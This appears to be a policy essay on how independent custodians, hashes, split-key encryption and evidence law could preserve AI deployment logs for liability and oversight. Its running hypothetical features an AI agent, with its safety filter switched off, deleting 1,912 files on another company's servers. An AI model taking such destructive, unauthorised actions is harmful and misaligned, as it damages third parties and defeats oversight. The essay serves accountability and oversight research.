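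An auditor that does other work for the developer can have a further conflict of interest. Goodfire's platform will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. If Goodfire later audited that monitoring in California, AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work could well apply.

LawAI's alternative is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged our developer's filter to be reliable would pay for the damaged servers with its own money. But insurers currently also have little information. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they do not know which models their customers run or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such controls.

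Mandatory insurance would therefore increase the need for reliable deployment records, but it would not make the insurer a neutral keeper of them. Before the accident, the insurer wants to know whether the filter works. Afterwards, it may have to pay the damaged company's claim, so it would benefit if the log of 10 June were hard to find.

A California proposal of November 2026 would have the state assign auditors to developers. This would stop developers from picking lenient auditors, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing the next job. But the state may lack the expertise to choose well, particularly while there are few qualified auditors, and developers will worry about giving their secrets to a firm they did not choose. An assigned auditor would also need an explicit right to keep copies or hashes, or it could be left with no notes, like the Illinois auditor.

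### Developer, auditor and custodian compared

The table's entries for a custodian assume that the developer deposits records or hashes promptly, before anyone has a reason to change them. Its figure for the effort of an audit comes from METR's work at Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent just over eleven weeks on one question.

| | Developer | Auditor | Custodian |
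|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Weak: the developer can usually edit records unnoticed | Moderate: a second copy exposes edits, but the auditor can alter its own files | Strong for anything already deposited |
| Authenticity | Strong against the developer, weaker in its favour | Good if the auditor collected the record itself | Good evidence of who deposited a record and when, but not that its contents are true |
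| Completeness | Potentially the best, but outsiders cannot confirm it | Limited to what the auditor examined | Limited to what the developer recorded and deposited, though missing deposits are visible |
| Availability | Often requires a court order | Depends on what the auditor could copy and how long it must keep it | Good with full copies; with hashes alone, the developer must still produce the content |
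| Link to the disputed fact | Has the most context, but the developer chooses what to show | Strong on whether conduct met the promise, if the audit covered that period | Weak without a clear index of deposits |
| Cost | Lowest, since the developer already stores many of the records | High: about 28 person-weeks for METR's one question | Low for hashes, high for full copies |
| Conflict of interest | Severe: the records may prove its own liability | Substantial if the developer chooses it, pays it or controls its access | Smaller, because it makes no judgement, but the developer may still pay it |

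## Designing a separate custodian

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to deposit both its safety commitments and its deployment records with an independent custodian. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed in September, the State of California asked officials to consider placing independent verifiers inside AI labs, but the order does not mention a custodian.

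The nearest existing arrangement is the third-party ledger for WhatsApp's AI features. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the internet company Cloudflare keeps this ledger, an append-only log of hashes of Meta's software, models and system prompts. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that the user's device checks the running code against the ledger before it sends a request. Cloudflare is therefore a custodian only for software. If our developer had the same arrangement, Cloudflare could show which gateway program the developer had registered by 10 June, but not that an engineer had switched off the filter or that an agent had deleted files.

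Anthropic and OpenAI have instead begun moving some logs to their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* quotes the bank Wells Fargo, which keeps its logs in its own systems under its own encryption keys while Anthropic runs the software that looks for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a similar system. This protects customers' secrets, but it would not help the damaged company much, because the customer who gave our agent its task might also be a defendant and would then have its own reasons not to preserve the log.

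### Full copies, encrypted copies or hashes

In the simplest design, the gateway sends the custodian every log entry, along with the customer's request and the model's reply. A court could then read any entry even if the developer had wiped its servers. But anyone who broke into the custodian's systems could also read every customer's conversations.

Encryption reduces that danger. The gateway encrypts each hour's records under a new key and sends the custodian only the encrypted file. It then splits the key into five shares and gives one to each of five organisations, any three of which can together rebuild the key.

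The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and there are three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The gateway picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The shares are the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The holders of 15 and 19 can see that the line rises by 4 at each step, so they count back from 15 to 11 to 7. A single share doesn't reveal the key, because a line through one point can have any height at *x* = 0. To require three shares, the gateway uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key.

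The custodian cannot tell whether an encrypted file contains the log or gibberish. The keyholders should therefore occasionally decrypt the records from a randomly chosen hour, under a confidentiality agreement, and check them against the root that the developer deposited at the time.

A custodian that holds only hashes can prove that somebody altered a record, but it cannot restore a lost one. If a record is deleted and a former employee or the customer has a copy, the custodian can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine, as long as whoever has the copy also has any random value used to create the hash.

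| If the developer... | Full copies | Encrypted copies with a split key | Hashes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes its data | The records survive | The records survive, and are readable if three keyholders still have their shares | The content is gone unless somebody else has a copy |
| Goes bankrupt | The records survive if the custody agreement does | The same, provided three keyholders remain willing to act | The content depends on whoever takes over the servers |
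| Refuses to cooperate | The custodian can release the records without it | Three keyholders and the custodian can release them without it | A court must compel the developer, and can then check what it hands over |

A custodian could use all three designs for different records. Published frameworks contain no secrets, so the custodian can keep full copies. Conversations are the most sensitive records and the least useful for proving that a filter was off, so sealed hashes may be enough for them. Encryption suits the gateway's log entries. A billion of them a day would fill about 187 terabytes in a year. Cloud storage costs very roughly $20 per terabyte per month, so keeping a year's entries would cost about $45,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer.

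With this mixture, the damaged company could still prove after the developer's bankruptcy that the filter was off and that the agent deleted 1,912 files. It might never learn what the customer had asked the agent to do.

### Lessons from brokers, aircraft and software

American stockbrokers have long had to give outsiders access to their records. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers also had to engage a third party that could download the records and had promised in writing to help regulators do the same.

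The SEC loosened both requirements in 2022. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a broker may now use an ordinary system if the system logs every change and deletion and can recreate the original record. One of the broker's own executives may now make the written promise instead of a third party. Brokers had long seen little benefit in unalterable storage, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2022). Another law firm, Goodwin (2022), expected SEC staff to keep asking for ordinary business records rather than the unalterable copies.

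The looser rule seems reasonable for routine inspections but is a poor model for a dispute about whether the company itself falsified a log, because the executive who vouches for the record works for the company. The promises also benefit regulators, not private claimants. But one newer provision is worth copying. It requires a cloud company that stores a broker's records to promise not to obstruct a trustee who is liquidating the broker. An AI custodian could make the same promise about a bankrupt developer's records.

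Rule 17a-4 also could not preserve messages that never entered the official system. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent on WhatsApp and personal phones. An agent that could bypass the gateway would leave the same gap in the records.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) likens an agent's own log to a logbook that the crew writes, and argues that a flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator controls its opening. But a sealed recorder can still lose evidence. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which held only two hours of sound, recorded over the accident because nobody cut its power in time. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours. A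 custodian likewise needs a way to stop routine deletion as soon as somebody reports an incident.

American law also limits who may hear these recordings. Accident investigators can publish relevant parts of the transcript but not the audio. A judge can let the parties to a lawsuit have the audio only after reviewing it privately and deciding that they need it for a fair trial. The same procedure would suit AI logs that contain trade secrets.

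In software escrow, a vendor deposits its source code with an agent, which gives it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Deposits are sometimes outdated or incomplete, so escrow agents offer to test whether the code can be built into a working program. *Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the developer would publish a hash of each deployed version and put the identical version in escrow.

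A deposited model would let a checker replay an output years later, but it would also be a very attractive target for thieves, especially if one custodian held several companies' models. For most purposes, it would be safer to legally require the developer to keep its old models and have it deposit only their hashes.

An escrow contract might also fail to protect the evidence if the developer goes bankrupt. US bankruptcy law protects customers' rights to escrowed software because those customers hold a licence. The damaged company in our example has no licence, so a liquidator might argue that the developer's duties to the custodian ended with the business. A statute could settle this by giving the custodian the right to keep and release its copies.

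### Who may open the records

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, describe intermediaries that hold sensitive information and release it only under conditions set in advance. These intermediaries usually have very little discretion. In one example, a patient at a Denver addiction clinic writes a letter confessing to cocaine use, and the clinic sends it if a random test shows the patient has used the drug again. A patient who is a doctor might address the letter to the board that could revoke their licence.

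A developer that deposits its logs accepts a similar risk, but a broken safety promise is much harder to identify than a failed drug test. The custodian should therefore act on things it can check, such as a court's order or a regulator's written demand, rather than have to decide whether the developer broke its promise.

| Who asks | What the custodian requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A demand that cites a legal power and specifies the records and period | Obtains the key and gives the regulator those records |
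| Party to a lawsuit | A court order | Gives the records to the judge or a neutral expert first, if the order says so |
| Person reporting an incident | Their own record of the event, with a time and network address | Stops destruction of the records for that period, but does not open them |
| User | Proof that the account is theirs | Checks the developer's copy of the user's sessions against the deposited hashes |

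Freezing records should require less evidence than opening them, because a freeze reveals nothing and costs very little. The damaged company could then get a freeze long before it had enough evidence to sue. If it traces the connection to the developer on 1 September and sends the custodian its server log, the custodian can freeze the 10 June records the same day. A court can decide later whether anyone may read them. The normal retention period must be long enough to allow this, since a 30-day limit would have removed the records by 10 July.

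Ayres and Unkovic's main proposal is an *allegation escrow*, which holds a complaint until somebody else complains about the same person. A custodian could hold incident reports in the same way. One report of an unexplained connection to a company's servers might not persuade a regulator to act, and the company may not want to announce a break-in. If three companies confidentially reported connections from the same developer in the same week, the custodian could forward all three reports to the regulator. Some complaints would never be matched, as Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge, so each company should remain free to go to the regulator alone.

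The custodian should tell the developer about every request to open records and give it a short time to object, perhaps ten working days, unless a court has ordered secrecy. It should also notify users before releasing their conversations, and record every opening in its own tamper-evident log. Anthropic already offers eligible organisations a log of access to their data, so the idea should not be new to developers.

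Trade secrets will cause most of the disputes. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes AI companies' worry, in talks with outside evaluators, that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. It also quotes the concern that information a company considers secret can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. A custodian has an easier task than an evaluator because it never needs to read the records. When somebody opens them, the developer should be able to propose redactions, but a judge or neutral expert should decide on them. If each field of an entry were encrypted under a separate key, a court could open the filter's status without exposing the system prompt.

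### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, for example once a company no longer needs the data. The law makes exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or that somebody needs for a legal claim, so a custodian could often keep a frozen record. But most records will never matter in a lawsuit, and a custodian can't keep them all forever just in case.

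The usual solution is to encrypt each user's data under a separate key and delete the key when the user asks. The encrypted file remains, so its hash still matches the log, but nobody can read the file. Deleting one of the hourly keys described above would make everybody's records for that hour unreadable, so the gateway would have to encrypt each user's data under that user's own key first. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, at least three holders must delete their shares. The developer must also delete its copy of the key and any readable copy of the data.

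A custodian can also delete the encrypted files and keep only their hashes, as in Crosby and Wallach's design. Tallam points out that if it discards the hashes too, nobody can check the part of the log from before a cutoff date.

A hash of personal data may itself be personal data. For example, hashing a user's IP address barely disguises it, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older and still common format, and a powerful graphics card can hash them all in about a second to find a match. A whole conversation is much harder to guess, but anyone who already has a copy could use the hash to confirm that the conversation took place.

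Sealed hashes mostly solve this problem. Once the developer has deleted both the record and the random value, nobody can feasibly test a guess against the remaining 32-byte hash. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. That should help a custodian that never received the random values, but not a developer that still has them.

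A dishonest developer might also destroy evidence and claim that it was fulfilling a privacy request, saying that the customer had asked it to erase the session of 10 June. Because the developer stores the customer's messages separately from the log, it can fulfil a genuine request without deleting the entry for 14:20, as long as that entry doesn't name the customer. The custodian should also log the date, reason and extent of each deletion.

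Some business customers want *zero data retention*, under which the developer analyses their prompts and replies and then discards them. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, and began keeping data for 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Anthropic argued that sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately will miss it. Customers objected strongly. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Palantir pressed for irrevocable guarantees of zero retention and Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work. Anthropic then developed the system that lets customers hold the logs.

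US prosecutors may make zero retention less attractive. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the Justice Department told them to consider whether a company's records can reliably show what its AI did and what human decisions surrounded it. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo specifically mentions zero retention but creates no new legal duties.

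A custodian could accommodate these customers by collecting the model version, the filter's status and the time of each action, but no prompts or replies. In the filter example, that would be enough to show the filter was off at 14:20. To show what the agent did to the damaged company, the custodian would also need the destination address and the command, which some customers will also consider confidential. Developers would have to tell customers before they sign up that zero retention does not cover these fields.

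### A new point of failure

Every design so far requires people to trust the custodian. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, argues that this is itself a weakness and endorses replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". In those terms, anyone who relies on the log of 10 June is vulnerable to a custodian that is careless, corrupt, hacked or insolvent.

Szabo's main example is the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. He helped build one and found that the authority cost far more than the cryptography because it needed so many people and procedures. Verisign charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the software that used it cost a few dollars. His point about cost now looks too pessimistic, because the nonprofit Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015 by automating nearly everything. His point about trust has held up better, since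 WoSign was a trusted third party when it backdated certificates.

Meta's arrangement with Cloudflare has the same weakness. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found that the log relies on "a centralized honest party". It classed this finding as informational rather than serious, perhaps because the log is only one of several protections. A log used to settle a lawsuit would need more than trust in one party. Outside witnesses could expose a custodian that showed different people different versions of the log.

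Witnesses cannot recover lost records, so Szabo's objection is strongest against a single custodian with the only surviving copy. Adding custodians reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of leaks. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year of losing its records and a 2% chance of leaking them, and that these failures are independent. With three custodians, there is a 0.0008% chance per year that all of them lose the records, but a 5.9% chance that at least one leaks them. Szabo warns that a loss of privacy is often irreversible. Keeping multiple copies is therefore a good idea for hashes and published promises, but a bad one for readable conversations.

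Split keys offer a better balance. If any three of five keyholders can open the records together, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough are corrupt to open the records improperly is about 0.12%. If each also has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance that too few shares survive is the same. Requiring four shares instead of three cuts the risk of improper access to 0.003% but raises the risk of losing access to 2.3%.

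These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently. If all five store their shares with the same cloud company or run the same software, a single flaw could expose or destroy every share. The keyholders should use different systems and have different interests. A university, an insurer and a consumer group, for example, are less likely to conspire than five companies that sell services to the developer.

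### Protecting the store

The best available security guidance is about evaluators rather than custodians. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts to rate the dangers of giving outsiders access to AI models. Google supported the project. The ratings are expert judgements, which the researchers call indicative.

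Almost any kind of access becomes riskier if credentials are stolen or if the access continues after it should have ended. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole login tokens from an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large amounts of customer data. The companies had trusted the chatbot's supplier, much as developers would have to trust a custodian.

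A custodian can avoid part of this risk because it doesn't need to log in to the developer's systems. The gateway can send deposits in one direction, so someone who breaks into the custodian can't use it to reach the developer's systems. The custodian's staff still need accounts, and the RUSI controls apply directly to those accounts. They include hardware security keys, the minimum access needed for each task, recorded sessions and credentials that expire automatically. When a court lets an expert examine the log for 10 June, the expert's account should cover only that log and stop working on a fixed date. The expert should also have to destroy any copies when the case ends.

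Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of accidental exposure as high for evaluation results, which can reveal a model's known weaknesses and defences. A custodian that receives such results as evidence for a system card should encrypt them even if they contain no personal data. Hurel and colleagues also note that in 2023 Meta gave an early LLaMA model to researchers it had vetted, and the full model still ended up on a public file-sharing network.

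### Paying for it, and paying for losses

A developer that pays its custodian directly can threaten to take its business elsewhere, as it can with an auditor. Funding custodians through a compulsory levy would weaken that threat. The US accounting regulator is already funded by fees that listed companies and brokers must pay. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, and that body could plausibly inspect custodians as well.

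There are far fewer frontier developers than listed companies, so a custodian funded by a levy on developers might get nearly all its income from five or six firms. If one went bankrupt, the custodian would lose a large share of its budget just as people began asking for that firm's records. It should therefore hold a reserve worth several years of costs and name a successor that keeps a current copy of everything it holds. The levy would also need to be required by law, because a developer that joined voluntarily could leave after its first embarrassing incident.

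Making the custodian liable for lost records would give it a reason to be careful, but ordinary damages would be difficult to calculate. If it lost the gateway log for 10 June, for example, the company harmed by the loss could not prove what the log would have shown, or that the log would have won its case. A fixed payment for each lost hour of records would remove the need to prove either. The payment would have to be large enough to matter to the custodian but small enough to insure. It should be higher if the custodian conceals the loss, because a custodian that discovered a missing file might otherwise say nothing and hope that nobody asked for it.

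## Getting the record accepted in court

Suppose the custodian kept its copies safe and the damaged company has sued the developer in a US federal court. The company has version 3 of the framework, entry 48,213, and a short proof that ties the entry to a root the custodian received at 14:21. The judge decides whether the jury may see the entry and, if so, the jury decides whether to believe it.

| Hurdle | Test in federal court | The entry for 14:20 |
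|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it make a fact that matters more or less probable? | Passes easily |
| Authenticity | Could a reasonable jury find that it is what the company says it is? | Needs a witness or a certificate |
| Hearsay | Is it a person's statement from outside the trial, offered as true? | Probably not, though the staff's notes are |
| Reliability | Are an expert's methods more likely than not reliable? | Applies to the experts who interpret the entry |
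| Weight | How far does the jury believe it? | Depends mostly on whether other records agree |

Relevance is rarely a problem. The Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by U.S. Courts, admit anything with "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable, unless a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. But Rule 407 could keep out part of the deployment record. If the developer installed a second filter on 20 June, the company could not use that change to prove negligence, though it could use the change to rebut a claim by the developer that a second filter had not been feasible.

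### What a certificate has to cover

The threshold for authenticity is low. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can meet it by describing the process or system that produced a record and showing that it gives an accurate result. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to do this in a written certificate instead of testifying in court. The other side must have notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. A certificate fails if the same information would have been inadequate as live testimony, according to the drafters' notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*.

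LexBlog gives the example of a computer's record of the USB devices connected to it. The certificate should describe how the operating system records a connection, how that process produces an accurate result, and how the printout reflects the stored data. For entry 48,213, the certificate would describe how the recorder tried to reach a forbidden address at 14:20:00, how it logged the result, where its clock got the time, and how somebody extracted the entry. Attaching tests that show the recorder detects when the filter is off would help.

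Courts have rejected certificates that did not show the evidence was reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a survey in the Texas Law Review, describes a Mississippi case about data from a UPS truck. The court held that the data were not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that collected them. In a New York case, the government's certificate for spreadsheets of encrypted messages did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. The survey found 19 federal opinions on Rule 901(b)(9) from January 2020 to April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another method, so having an engineer testify is still the usual fallback.

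The engineer who runs the gateway is the best person to sign the certification, but she works for the developer, which is the defendant. The company can question her under oath or ask the developer to admit that the log is genuine, which will be hard to deny if the log came from the developer's own servers. The custodian's staff know nothing about the filter and can certify only their own system, which received a root at 14:21.

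### What a matching hash establishes

Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that copied data has the same hash as the original, so no witness needs to appear. According to the drafters' notes, it is "highly improbable" that files with matching hashes differ, but the other side can still argue that the contents are hearsay or that somebody else put the data there.

In the filter example, a match would show that the entry in court is the one whose fingerprint reached the custodian at 14:21. It would not show that the recorder's test worked, that no engineer had typed the line by hand, or that the log was complete. According to *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)*, a qualified person can also certify that the hashes differ and that the copy has therefore been altered. The company would want such a certificate if the developer produced a log that it had edited in September.

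The rule is a slightly awkward fit for a custodian that holds only fingerprints. Its drafters had in mind a technician who copies a hard drive and hashes both versions, but this custodian has never seen the original. The notes allow other reliable means of identification, so a Merkle proof would probably qualify. A judge unfamiliar with Merkle proofs may still want someone to explain the proof in person.

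The developer might instead claim that the damaged company had used AI to fake its own server log. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) to handle such claims. Under the draft, as described in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the accuser must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fabricated. If it does, the other side must prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The committee is holding the draft in reserve. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. The damaged company could prepare for such a challenge by depositing a hash of its server log on the day it finds the damage, though this wouldn't rule out a forgery made earlier that day.

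### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion. The recorder wrote entry 48,213 automatically, so most federal courts would probably not treat it as hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a map marker Google Earth had placed automatically from GPS coordinates was not hearsay. The court said that a marker placed and labelled by hand would be hearsay.

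People did write the waiver at 11:40 and any notes about the repair. The company can use these against the developer fairly freely, because the hearsay rule excludes an opponent's own statements, including those its employees make about matters within their jobs. The developer has a harder time using the same notes in its defence. It will usually need the exception for business records in Rule 803(6), which has five conditions:

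- Somebody with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- The business kept the record in the course of its regular activity.
- Making such records was a regular practice.
- A qualified witness or a certificate confirms all this.
- The other side does not show that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

A duty manager's note from 18:05 on 10 June would probably qualify as a business record, but a reconstruction that the developer's lawyers commissioned in September probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a statement its train driver had given two days after a collision. The Supreme Court excluded it because such reports were mainly useful for litigation, not for running a railway.

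A deposit helps with the first condition by proving that the note existed on 10 June, but it does not show that the writer knew what had happened. The outside custodian cannot supply the confirming witness unless one of its staff knows the developer's routines. A certificate under Rule 902(13) or 902(14) proves only authenticity, so the developer would have to prove the business-records conditions separately.

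*Rule 803* also lets a party use the absence of an entry in a regularly kept record to prove that something did not happen. Our developer might produce a maintenance register that lists no outage for that afternoon. The company could then cite the recorder's entries, or a gap in the custodian's deposits, as a reason not to trust the register.

### Reliability and the stalled Rule 707

The case may need experts to explain a replay of the model or a zero-knowledge proof. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. New techniques will face awkward questions, such as why TOPLOC set its error limit and measured its accuracy on the same experiments.

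The rules are less clear when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert witness. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In our case, an employee might testify that a chatbot had read the logs and concluded that the outage caused the damage. Bellin looks to hearsay law for a solution, but the advisory committee thinks hearsay law probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

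The committee proposed a new Rule 707 instead. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It would have exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an association of trial lawyers objected that the rule could cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants.

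In May 2026 the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence, added a notice requirement, and required an expert except in exceptional circumstances, but it did not send the new version out for comment. Baker Botts reports that outside experts at a meeting on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they revive it, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the Texas survey.

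The revised rule would probably apply to the chatbot's conclusion about the cause but not to entry 48,213, because "filter off" is a measurement rather than the kind of opinion an expert gives. The draft note has judges consider what records the AI system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent bodies have evaluated it. Furman also includes a suggested warning to juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

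The entry's weight will depend mainly on whether other records support it. If the company's own server log shows the same connection at 14:20:07, and the alert from 13:05 shows that the filter was still off, the developer will need a good explanation for all three records.

### Laws that presume a record is intact

Some legal systems reduce what a party must prove about a record it offers as evidence. If the record comes from an approved service or passes a technical check, the court presumes certain facts unless the other side disproves them.

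| Law | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| EU, qualified timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data have not changed |
| EU, qualified electronic archive | The data are intact and come from the stated source, for as long as the provider preserves them |
| EU, qualified electronic ledger | The records are intact and in their true chronological order |
| China, data stored on a blockchain | If technical verification succeeds, the court may find that the data have not changed since upload |
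| Vermont, record on a blockchain | The record is authentic, and the recorded date and time of its entry are correct |

The EU's eIDAS Regulation has covered timestamps since 2016, and a 2024 amendment added archives and ledgers. A national authority supervises each "qualified" provider, and an outside body audits it at least every two years. Courts may not reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it must prove that it is accurate. A qualified ledger must have a qualified provider, so posting a root on Ethereum does not by itself create a legal presumption.

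If our custodian obtained a qualified timestamp for each root, a European court would presume that the 14:21 root existed at that time and had not changed. The developer could try to prove otherwise. The regulation would not make the court presume that the filter was off, because the presumption covers only the file, not the event it describes.

Chinese courts reached a similar position through a small copyright case. In 2018 Huatai Yimei, a media company, accused a firm called Daotong of publishing an article without permission. An evidence-preservation service had automatically captured the web page and its source code, hashed them, and recorded the hash on the Bitcoin and Factom blockchains. The Hangzhou Internet Court examined whether the service was independent of Huatai Yimei, whether the capture was reliable, and whether the hash of the evidence submitted in court matched the one on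 the blockchains. It accepted the evidence and awarded 4,000 yuan, roughly $600. The court said it should not reject blockchain evidence for being new or lower its standards for it.

An outsider captured the page used as evidence in the Hangzhou case, which gave it an advantage over our gateway log. China's Supreme People's Court addressed this difference in its online litigation rules, which took effect in August 2021. If a party gives reasons to doubt that the data were genuine *before* upload, the court must examine their source and how they were produced, along with any corroborating evidence. If nobody can reasonably explain or corroborate the data, the court must not accept them as authentic. A matching hash would therefore do little to help a developer that had uploaded a false "filter on" entry.

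Vermont's 2016 statute expressly excludes the truth of a record's contents from its presumption. American presumptions are also fairly weak. Under Federal Rule 301, a presumption normally requires the other side to produce some contrary evidence but does not shift the burden of persuading the jury.

A presumption that a record's contents are accurate would be dangerous. In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Prosecutors relied on the Post Office's faulty accounting system, Horizon, to help convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in local branches. Most of them had no access to the evidence that would have exposed the system's errors. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024. The company in the filter example would be in much the same position if a court presumed that a developer's log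 was accurate.

### What follows when a record is gone

Suppose the developer deleted the log on 10 July under a 30-day retention policy, and the custodian has only hashes. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. The company must clear several tests:

1. The developer had a duty to preserve the log because it anticipated a lawsuit, or one had begun.
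2. The log disappeared because the developer did not take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore or replace it.
4. The loss harms the company's case, or the developer intended to deprive the company of the evidence.

If the company proves harm but not intent, the judge may order only what is necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the company tell the jury about the deletion. If it proves intent, the judge may presume that the log was unfavourable to the developer, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the developer. *Rule 37(e) the New Law of Electronic Spoliation* explains that several appeals courts used to allow the presumption for mere negligence, but the 2015 rule ended this for electronic records. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes the required intent as a specific intent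 to deprive the other party of the evidence, which is hard to prove against a developer that followed its usual deletion schedule.

An outside deposit helps at several of these steps. A hash labelled "gateway log, 10 June, 12:00 to 18:00" makes it very hard to deny that such a log existed. The custodian's routine checks could narrow down when the log disappeared. If the developer produced it for a random check on 20 August but not for another on 15 September, the deletion came between those dates. If the company's letter of complaint arrived on 1 September, the developer would have to explain why the log was deleted around that time.

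If the custodian had a full copy, the company could replace the log. The court could not then impose a sanction under Rule 37(e), but the company would have the evidence itself, which is a better remedy. If the custodian loses a record that the developer deposited properly, a court would probably not blame the developer, since the rule's drafters gave the failure of a cloud service as an example of an event outside a party's control.

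Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic records, and an edited log does not obviously count as lost. In *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* (2016), the plaintiffs had apparently altered the addresses in their emails. The New York judge applied the rule even though the defendants had recovered the original versions, and barred the plaintiffs from relying on the altered emails. He added that he could have used the court's inherent powers if the rule had not applied.

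Rule 37(e) does not cover records that were never created, so a developer that kept no log of its filter risks less under this rule than one that kept a log and deleted it. Fixing this requires a separate duty to create the log.

### The EU's presumption of a defective product

Missing evidence has a more direct effect under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Our agent was in use by June 2026, so for this part we assume that the same events involved an agent released in 2027.

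The damaged company still could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. But a customer who lost family photographs stored on the company's servers could claim for their destruction, because she did not use them professionally.

Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The company's server log and version 3 of the framework might be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter for a log with tens of thousands of entries. The developer can also ask for evidence from her if it shows that it needs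 the evidence for its defence.

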